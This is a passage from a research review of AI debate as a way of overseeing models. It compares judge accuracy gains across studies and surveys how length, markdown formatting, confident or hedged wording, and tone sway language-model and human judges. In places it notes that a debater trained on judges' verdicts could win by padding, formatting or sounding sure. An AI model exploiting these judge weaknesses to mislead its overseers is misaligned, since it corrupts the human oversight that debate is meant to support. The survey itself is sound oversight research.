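| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
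| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate improved the judges' accuracy in three pairings and had no detectable effect in two. The samples for those two were large enough that a gain of 3 to 5 points would probably have shown up.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with a two-part condition. One part is that the critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees the answer alone. In the three successful pairings the critic was better, and adding it brought the judge within 3 points of the critic's own score. In the other two the critic had almost no advantage. It isn't enough for the debater to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

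The judge must also check the critic's claims. Judges in the successful pairings nearly always did, but judges in the two unsuccessful pairings checked less once they had a critic.

The five pairings can't show whether accuracy gains require both a good critic and a judge that checks, because each pairing had both or neither. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Checking may not be needed for accuracy to rise, since a judge that simply copied a more accurate critic would also improve. Checking matters more when the critic is wrong or is trying to mislead. A judge that doesn't check might be especially easy to sway with confident wording, but these experiments don't test that.

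Rebuttals again did not measurably improve accuracy. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening position did as well as those that read the full debate, and 94–99% of their verdicts were the same. On the programming tasks, adding another consultant with its own answer to defend did not clearly change one judge's accuracy (+2.1 points, p = 0.24) and lowered the other's (−5.6 points, p = 0.003). This design differs from Arnesen's double consultancy, in which the two advocates defended opposite answers to the same question.

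### How fragile is the gain?

The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. Elasky and colleagues reran the judging for their Qwen3.5-122B debates with a simpler prompt, with a stronger judge, and with both:

| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +3.3 | +1.9 (not significant) |

The gain shrank because scores with consultancy rose from about 69 to as high as 82, while scores with debate stayed between 83 and 85. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own check, and the smaller judge responded by overruling correct answers. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the test on the puzzle pairings, so those gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points might also shrink with a different prompt.

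Faulty answer keys can distort the result too. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers with debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The team blamed the benchmark and later found at least one flaw in 57% of its tasks, such as tests that reject valid code. If a test rejects valid code, a judge persuaded by a sound argument to accept that code is marked wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the team looked for it after debate had done badly.

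### Why macro-F1 is not accuracy

The gains that Elasky and colleagues report can't go directly beside the accuracy gains from other studies. To calculate macro-F1, one first scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers. For the incorrect ones,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

where a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects. The score for correct answers works the same way with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

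Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones (invented figures). A judge that accepts every answer is 70% accurate, but it never catches an error, so its macro-F1 is only 41%. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, and judges scored on accuracy would get some credit just for agreeing.

Suppose that a judge without a critic accepts 68 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the wrong ones. With a critic, it accepts 66 and rejects 14. Its accuracy rises 6 points, from 74% to 80%, and its macro-F1 rises about 15 points, from 58% to 73%. The gain in macro-F1 is larger because wrong answers are the minority, so catching eight more of them greatly improves the score for that group.

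Elasky and colleagues give enough detail for a rough conversion of one comparison, between a judge that sees only the answer and a judge that also sees the critic's opening position. They report how much more or less often the judge accepted right and wrong answers once it saw the critic. If we assume that the proposer was right as often as when it solved the tasks directly, the gains are:

| Judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Approximate gain in accuracy |
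|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +18.5 | +10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +17.7 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +14.0 | +17 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −1.6 | −1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | +2 |

For Opus 4.5, the gain in accuracy is larger than the gain in macro-F1, because on its own this judge rejected too many right answers, and most answers were right. A gain in macro-F1 therefore doesn't convert to accuracy at a fixed rate. The split between pairings appears on both measures, but a 14-point gain in macro-F1 is not equivalent to a 14-point loss of accuracy from presentation.

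### Judges that already know the answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests language models on the same claims about little-known technologies that its human participants judged. Claude Opus 4.5 again argued both sides. Unlike the human participants, most of the models were already accurate before the debate, with the five larger ones starting between 85% and 93%.

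GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash rose by 3 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o fell by less than 2, but none of these three changes was significant. Three small open models all became less accurate. The drop was significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly what it would get by guessing.

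The samples are small, with about 200 verdicts per model, so GPT-5.2's improvement is a net gain of 11 correct verdicts and Sonnet 4's decline is a net loss of 12. There were also only 100 distinct debates, each shown in two orders, so the evidence is weaker than 200 independent verdicts would be.

A judge that starts at 85% accuracy has to correct its wrong answers at nearly six times the rate at which it abandons right ones to break even, because it has far more right answers than wrong ones. Sonnet 4, the only model also tested with consultancy, fell short of this rate with both protocols. Its accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56% with consultancy (p = 0.041). It finished 2.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but was still less accurate than when it judged without either.

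The researchers also instructed judges to hold a true or false belief about each technology, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%) and GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) but did not significantly change it for the other three judges. When Sonnet 4 was told to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate. This is weak evidence about how debate affects mistaken beliefs, because a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions.

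### Gains by task and baseline

Gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless the table gives macro-F1. For Kenton's results, the table shows only which protocol did better, because the paper's text doesn't give the size of the difference.

| Task | Baseline | Experiment | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Unaided judge | Khan and colleagues | +28 |
| Hidden text | Unaided judge | Kenton and colleagues | Positive for three of four judges |
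| Hidden text | Assigned consultancy | Khan and colleagues | +22 |
| Hidden text | Assigned consultancy | Arnesen and colleagues | +9 |
| Hidden text | Double consultancy | Arnesen and colleagues | +2 |
| Hidden text | Open consultancy | Kenton and colleagues | Negative |
| Mathematics, logic and knowledge, nothing hidden | Unaided judge | Kenton and colleagues | Positive for one judge, unclear for one, negative for two |
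| Mathematics, logic and knowledge, nothing hidden | Assigned consultancy | Kenton and colleagues | Positive |
| Mathematics, logic and knowledge, nothing hidden | Open consultancy | Kenton and colleagues | About zero for the strongest judge, negative for weaker ones |
| Code, nothing hidden | Open consultancy | Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B as judge | +14.0 macro-F1, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
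| Code, nothing hidden | Open consultancy | Elasky and colleagues, two weaker pairings | +1.4 and −0.2 macro-F1 |
| Puzzles, nothing hidden | Open consultancy | Elasky and colleagues, two pairings | +14.0 and +15.7 macro-F1 |
| Claims about technology | Same judge before the debate | *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 | +5.6 |
| Claims about technology | Same judge before the debate | The same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.3 |
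| Claims about technology | Assigned consultancy, final accuracy | The same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.4 |

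## How far do length and formatting alone move a judge?

Most measurements of how length and formatting affect judges come from outside debate. A judge, usually a language model, sees a question and two chatbot answers, then picks the better one or calls a tie. When the two answers have the same content, some language models pick the formatted one almost 90% of the time and the longer one about 70% of the time. People seem to react less, at least to formatting. The effect on language models is much smaller when one answer is clearly better. Few experiments measure it in a way that can be compared directly with the accuracy gain from debate.

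### Four measures of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least four different quantities:

| Measure | What it counts | Comparable with a debate gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between equal answers | How often the judge picks the longer or more formatted answer when neither is better | No, because there is no correct choice |
| Flip rate | The share of verdicts that change after someone rewrites one of the answers | Only as an upper limit on lost accuracy |
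| Regression coefficient | How strongly a feature predicts real votes, after allowing for which models wrote the answers | No, because the feature may go along with quality |
| Change in accuracy | How much less (or more) often the judge picks the correct answer when only the presentation changes | Yes, both are in percentage points of accuracy |

The flip rate is only an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, because verdicts can change in either direction. Suppose padding one answer to each of 100 questions changes eight verdicts from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The flip rate is 11%, but accuracy falls by only 5 points.

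These judges usually say which answer is better overall, while a debate judge has to say which one is correct. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that language-model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves, so a change in preference need not mean a change in accuracy.

### Length and language-model judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides the most recent controlled figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then an expanded version that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five models judged the pairs, and an unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie.

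The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It is +1 if the judge always picks the longer answer, −1 if it always picks the shorter one, and 0 if it has no preference. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge picked the longer answer 70% of the time and the shorter one 30%, or that it picked the longer answer 40% of the time and called a tie on the rest. If we split ties evenly between the two answers, the longer answer's share is 70% in both cases.

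| Judge | Score with a basic prompt | Share choosing the longer answer, ties split | Score when told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 72% | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 70% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 62% | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | +0.06 |

The verdict shift is half the score. If a judge picks each of two equally long answers half the time, and padding one raises its share to 70%, the shift is 20 points. Length therefore shifted these judges' verdicts by −6 to +22 points.

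The differences between models are less certain than they look. With 50 pairs and few ties, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.25 to 0.3 on either side of each score. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, but Claude's score of −0.12 is consistent with no preference. The preferences also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o went from neutral to a moderate preference for length when Soumik told it to reason first. Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

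The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, which is reasonable, but it means the longer answer was not always the padded one.

A second test paired 25 long answers, averaging 485 words, with copies cut to about 40% of their length. This time the longer answers were more complete, and the judges preferred them 88–100% of the time. This shows that Claude's and GPT-4o's low scores did not come from a general dislike of long answers. The result is less informative about Llama and the Gemini models, since a judge that chose only by length would also have picked the more complete answers.

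Earlier studies found a preference for length too, but their figures are on different scales. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's choices between pairs of chatbot conversations with choices people had already made. Both models disagreed with the person more often when the person had chosen the shorter conversation than when the person had chosen the longer one. The difference in disagreement rates was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

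That 0.328 measures something different from Soumik's scores. It can be positive for a judge that picks the longer answer exactly as often as people do. Suppose people and the judge each pick the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, but disagree on 12 pairs in each direction. The judge then disagrees on 12 of the 40 pairs where people chose the shorter answer (30%) and 12 of the 60 where they chose the longer one (20%), which gives a score of 0.10. So the 0.328 shows that the models disagreed with people at a higher rate when people chose the shorter answer, but not how much stronger the models' preference for length was.

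Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured how often judges changed their verdict when an answer was lengthened. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, and a language model then lengthened an answer without improving it. Six judges kept their original verdict in 88.4% to 97.7% of cases, compared with 97.0% to 99.9% when they saw the original pair again. Beyond this background inconsistency, lengthening changed about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 11% of those of Qwen2-72B, the judge it affected most.

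As the answers grew longer, some judges favoured them more and others less. Even if every changed verdict had gone from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by at most 12 points for the worst judge and about 2 for the best.

### Length and people

The evidence about people is mostly observational. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected judgments of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers judged each pair on a smartphone, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.

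This comparison did not control for quality. The 30 models differed greatly in how well they wrote Hindi or Tamil, and a model that writes good Hindi may also give longer answers because it includes more information. The 10 points above an even split therefore combine any preference for length with a preference for better answers.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji came closer to separating the two by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Some answers with factual errors were rated above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human judges, but the raters were choosing the better answer overall, and a very short answer can be correct without being much use.

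The largest set of human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, estimated how strongly length and formatting predicted those votes. The standard ranking method gives each model a strength β and assumes that the difference between two models' strengths determines how likely each is to win. LMSYS added a term for style:

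log-odds that answer A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ × z

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. The style difference z is proportional, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. The coefficient γ is the estimated effect of one unit of z on the log-odds, and for length it was 0.249. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount wins 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model.

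Correcting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A 6-point advantage on each vote is enough to cause shifts this large because many models have similar scores.

It isn't clear whether length sways people or language models more. Watts and colleagues found people slightly more biased than GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) suggests the opposite. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a language model compares other models' answers with those of a reference model. When its developers used a statistical model to predict what the judge would have preferred at equal length, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge probably favored length more than the voters did. The languages, tasks and judges all differ, so both findings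 may be right.

### Formatting and language-model judges

Formatting has a larger effect than length on most language-model judges. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained a particular feature, such as bold text, and made a copy of each with only that feature removed, giving 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.75%, and the version with lists 75.75%, counting each tie as half a win. The margin of error is about 4 to 6 points. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version 50% of the time, so these features shifted verdicts by roughly 40, 37 and 26 points.

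Zhang and colleagues also tested six smaller models, most of them built to score answers during training. Five preferred bold text, choosing it 77.5% to 99.25% of the time, and the sixth preferred plain text. The models also disagreed about emojis. One chose the version with emojis 97% of the time and another 15%. A debater that learned to suit one of these judges could therefore do worse with another.

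In 2025, four of Soumik's five judges also strongly preferred formatted answers. The test used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders so a preference for the first answer would cancel out. On the same scale as before, the scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Halving these scores gives verdict shifts of 38, 36, 34, 20 and 5 points.

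Some of the preference for markdown may be sensible, since judges could be partly rewarding readability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, where a numbered layout can make the steps easier to follow. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). These results fit that explanation, but each is based on only ten questions. Whether judges are rewarding readability matters little for debate, because a more readable layout does not make an answer more likely to be true.

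Telling the judges to reason step by step reduced the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But the same instruction made GPT-4o and Claude favor longer answers more, so it doesn't reduce every kind of sensitivity to style.

Training can magnify even a small preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores answers during training, on data from which they had removed every answer containing bold text. It still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. When they added pairs of answers in which the bold version was marked as better, equal to 0.7% of the data, the preference rose to 88%. A similar addition for lists raised that preference from 51% to 77.5%. A chatbot trained with these reward models produced more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model had seen none of the added pairs. As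 they point out, changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content. A debater trained on a similar judge's verdicts could use the same shortcut.

Formatting is easy to remove. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, and a debate designer could show the judge plain text. Padding is harder to remove because software cannot easily tell it from useful detail, but a word limit restricts how much a debater can add.

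### Formatting and people

People seem to care much less about formatting. Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the markdown pairs and chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. The margin of error for the two people is about 13 points, so they may have had no preference. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. The sample is tiny and one of the two had designed the experiment, but the gap between 57% and 97% is too wide to be due to chance alone.

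The Chatbot Arena votes are consistent with this. After controlling for length, the coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Even an answer that was one unit ahead on all three would win only about 52% of the time against an equally strong model. In a separate analysis of Arena votes, Zhang and colleagues found that the answers people preferred contained more bold text and lists than the ones they rejected, but not more emojis. GPT-4's preferred answers had more of all three, and its preference for bold text and lists was typically stronger than people's.

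The companies that rank models by user votes still think style matters enough to correct for it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time, and LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count to Arena's style correction.

### Why vote data can credit style with quality

A feature's coefficient can depend heavily on what else is in the analysis. When LMSYS included formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, or for something correlated with length.

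The apparent effect of length could come partly from quality. The ranking method accounts for some models being better on average, but not for the same model answering some questions better than others. Suppose a model usually gives a bare result, but on one question it works through the steps and catches a mistake. That answer is both longer and better. If people vote for it because it is right, the analysis still credits some of those votes to length. LMSYS gives almost this example as a limitation of its analysis and says it hopes to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

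The 6-point advantage for longer answers on Chatbot Arena is therefore an unreliable estimate of the effect of padding. It is probably too high if people mostly prefer longer answers for their content, but it could be too low if much of the extra length in real answers is filler that they dislike.

### Why ties exaggerate the effect

Experiments that compare equally good answers isolate presentation well, but they test it only on undecided judges, who are the easiest to sway.

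As a rough calculation, suppose padding raises an undecided judge's chance of choosing an answer from 50% to 70%, a shift of about 0.85 in log-odds. The same shift against an answer the judge would otherwise choose 90% of the time lowers that figure to 79%, a change of 11 points instead of 20. For an answer the judge would otherwise choose 98% of the time, the drop is about 2.5 points. This assumes the shift is constant in log-odds. It could well be smaller when there is real evidence to weigh, if judges use style mainly to break ties.

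The models' low rate of ties may inflate the figures further. People called 24% of Soumik's pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, a tie. With the basic prompt, four of the five models did so only 3–4% of the time. When a model picks a winner between two equally good answers, it may base the choice on formatting, the most visible difference between them.

Ye and colleagues found that biases in general had less effect on their mathematics and science questions than on ordinary chatbot answers, and they suggest that this is because the gap in quality was clearer. They mostly tested different biases on the two sets, so the comparison is only suggestive. Soumik's results offer a more direct check, because the same five models also judged 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features:

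| Judge | Markdown score on equal answers | Accuracy on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 73.4% |

The two judges that liked markdown most were also the most accurate. If a preference for formatting on equal answers regularly led judges to pick worse answers, we would expect these two to be less accurate than the others. With only five models, the pattern could be a coincidence, and LLMBar's distractions are not limited to formatting. The Gemini models may also be better judges overall, which would hide any harm from formatting. Still, a judge can clearly have a large preference between equal answers and judge well when the answers differ.

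### Questions with a known answer

Comparing the effect of style with the gain from debate would require judges to answer the same questions twice, once with plain answers and once with the wrong answer padded or formatted. The drop in accuracy would measure the effect of style. LLMBar has known answers but no matching version without the distractions, so it can't be used to measure how much the distractions reduce accuracy.

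Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, came closer to this design. They took questions with verifiable answers from RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and had a language model lengthen only the wrong answer. Their judge, a small model called Qwen3-4B, scored 73.9 when it answered immediately and 83.5 when it reasoned first.

It is unclear whether these scores measure accuracy or consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same, because Jayarao and colleagues describe them both ways. They are hard to interpret as accuracy on comparable questions. Without reasoning, the judge got 77% of the ordinary RewardBench reasoning questions right but scored 88% on the padded ones, and it would be strange if padding the wrong answers had helped the judge avoid them. If the scores measure consistency, padding changed about 26% of verdicts without reasoning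 and 17% with it, and some of those changes may have been from wrong to right.

On that reading, padding mattered most where the judge was already performing poorly. Without reasoning, about 41% of verdicts changed on a set of deliberately difficult chatbot comparisons, but only 12% on the reasoning questions. Letting the model reason first reduced these figures to 28% and 5%. By contrast, when Soumik's judges compared equally good answers, step-by-step reasoning left most judges' preference for length at least as strong as before. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a judge resist padding when there is a mistake to find, but does little when both answers are equally good.

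## How far do expressed confidence and tone alone move a judge?

Unlike bold type, the words "I'm certain" may be evidence that an answer is right. A judge who trusts a speaker more when she sounds sure is using evidence if the speaker is usually right at those times, but is only responding to style if the speaker sounds equally sure when she is wrong.

People follow confident wording almost completely when they have nothing else to go on, but ignore it when they can see the correct answer. Language-model judges vary widely. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to correct answers barely lowered some judges' accuracy but lowered one judge's by 47 points. There is much less evidence about emotional tone.

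### Informative and detached confidence

Expressed confidence is informative if a speaker is right more often when she sounds more confident, and detached if she is right equally often no matter how confident she sounds.

In a hypothetical example, a judge decides 100 debates and would get 80 right on the evidence alone. In 20 of the harder ones, she instead sides with whichever debater sounds more confident. She would have got 12 of those 20 right on the evidence alone.

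- If confidence is informative and the surer debater is right in 16 of the 20, her total rises from 80 to 84.
- If confidence is detached and the surer debater is right in 10, her total falls to 78.
- If the debater with the wrong answer tends to sound surer, so that the surer one is right in only 4, her total falls to 72.

The judge responds equally strongly to confidence in all three cases. Following the more confident debater helps her only if that debater is right more than 12 times in 20, which is how often she would be right alone. When confidence is unrelated to which debater is right, following it lowers her accuracy to that of a coin toss.

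Some experiments measure how judges respond to confident or hesitant wording that was added regardless of whether the answer was right. Others show people how sure a model really was, which may indicate whether its answer is right. The two kinds of experiment can produce very different results.

### People with little else to go on

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI agent's answer about the capital of an unfamiliar country or look it up later. Participants saw only the words before the answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They relied on confident openings about 90% of the time and on hesitant ones about 10%.

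This 80-point gap is probably close to the largest effect wording can have, since participants had no other information and could freely look up the answer. They also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" about 90% of the time. Sounding certain therefore didn't increase reliance compared with a plain statement, but sounding unsure removed almost all of it.

In the main test of wording in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people read full explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated how likely the model's answer was to be correct. Each explanation came in one of three lengths and stated that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's estimates fell with each step down in stated confidence.

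Longer explanations also raised people's estimates without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The shortest version contained only the answer and a statement of confidence.

The models wrote a new explanation for each version, so the content varied somewhat. The unsure-sounding explanations often included reasons for doubt, and one began with doubts about answer A but ended with a recommendation of answer D. Some of the effect may therefore come from the explanations' content rather than from how sure they sounded.

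A similar effect appears with medical questions. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people, some of whom could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, such as the one in the title, lowered people's confidence in the system.

Tone has much less effect on people who can check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people used a reference answer to mark answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

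A debate judge is between these extremes because she has quotations and rebuttals to weigh but no reference answer. She may be as hard to sway as the nine markers when the evidence seems decisive, but behave more like Zhou's participants when she can't choose between the two cases.

### Seeing how sure a model is

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what people gain from seeing a model's confidence as well as its answer. Their main analysis covers 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions and said how likely they were to be right. The researchers built the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, so that a model would have to reason rather than repeat a memorized answer.

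Participants then had a chance to revise. One group saw nothing new, another saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 8B, and the last group also saw the model's own estimate of the probability that it was right. All figures are percentages:

| Group | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8 → 65.2 | 68.1 → 69.2 |
| Model's answer | 63.0 → 69.0 | 66.7 → 77.7 |
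| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4 → 69.9 | 68.5 → 84.5 |

After subtracting the small changes in the first group, seeing the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and seeing the answer with its confidence raised it by 7.1. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213). Overconfidence, the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy, rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 when the confidence was also shown, a difference that is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.011).

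The stated confidence therefore changed how sure people felt more than how often they were right. It may still have improved accuracy slightly, since the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +4 points for the extra gain.

The result was disappointing even though the models' confidence was useful. When a model claimed to be more than 90% sure, it was right 77–80% of the time. Otherwise, it was right only 50–52% of the time, about what it would get by guessing, so people should have ignored its answer even when it claimed to be 85% sure.

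The models' confidence was informative but on a misleading scale. Nobody had told participants how to read it, and they misread it. When the model was 80–90% sure, seeing its answer lowered participants' accuracy by about 3 points, whether or not they also saw the percentage. Their overconfidence rose by 13 points without the percentage and 16 with it.

Overconfidence does not in itself make a debate judge's verdict wrong when she only has to pick a side. But it can do harm indirectly if she can stop the debate early, as Michael's judges could.

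### Can people learn which confidence to trust?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn from experience. In each of three versions, 25 new participants were asked 50 questions about capitals and found out after each one whether they had been right to rely on the agent. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. A good decision meant relying on the agent when it was right or looking up the answer when it was wrong.

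When the agent sounded sure only on right answers and unsure only on wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In the second version, the agent sounded sure on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Anyone who followed the wording would have scored 75% in those rounds, and participants scored 76%. The wording was accurate again in the remaining 30 rounds, but participants scored only 86%, as if they no longer trusted it.

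In the third version, five right answers among the first 20 sounded unsure. Participants scored 66% in those rounds but recovered to 98% afterwards. Misplaced confidence therefore lowered scores less at first than misplaced hesitation did, but its effect lasted longer. These groups are small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't trying, which probably raised the scores.

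Feedback made this learning possible. But a judge supervising a model that knows more than she does often won't find out which confident claims were false, so she may not learn when to discount them.

Steyvers and colleagues examined whether people are better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when its wording matches its internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, then measured how often people rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. For GPT-3.5, people scored 59% with the model's usual explanations and 69% with matched wording. The model's internal confidence scored 75% on the same measure.

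The 69% is somewhat optimistic, since the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" were chosen to give the best results on the same data. The average over all the cut-offs tried was 65%, which is still an improvement.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They rarely knew the subject, so realizing that a model was probably wrong didn't tell them which of the other three options was right. This is less of a problem in a debate over two answers, because a reason to doubt one is a reason to pick the other. Informative confidence could therefore help a debate judge more than it helped these participants.

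### Language-model judges and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces EMBER, a benchmark that adds words of certainty or uncertainty to answers without changing whether they are right. GPT-4o inserted the phrases into right and wrong answers alike, so an answer's expressed confidence does not indicate whether it is right. People checked that the results read naturally.

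In the first task, judges had a reference answer and marked another answer as correct or incorrect. The answers they marked came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing chatbot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers they accepted before and after hedging.

| Judge | GPT-4's answers, plain → hedged | New Bing's answers, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 73.7 | 88.9 → 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 → 88.5 | 87.6 → 86.9 |
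| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 → 91.8 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 → 77.4 | 77.6 → 75.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 → 47.8 | 92.4 → 66.6 |

GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on one set of answers and 6.6 on the other, and Llama 3 8B lost 47.2 and 25.8. GPT-4 Turbo's score barely changed. These losses are surprising because the judges only had to compare each answer with the reference.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from how the judges interpreted their task. One hedged answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives a name. A judge could reasonably treat that as a refusal to answer, even if the name is right.

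Hedging also made judges better at rejecting wrong answers. For GPT-4o judging GPT-4's answers, the gain was 6.5 points. But 84% of GPT-4's answers were right, so hedging all of them would lower GPT-4o's overall accuracy by about 15 points. If half had been wrong, as in assigned consultancy, the loss would be about 6 points.

EMBER's other task is closer to debate. The judge saw one right and one wrong response to an instruction and had to choose between them. There were 823 pairs, and each judge saw them in both orders. The table gives the judges' accuracy as percentages:

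| Judge | Both plain | Only the right one hedged | Only the wrong one hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
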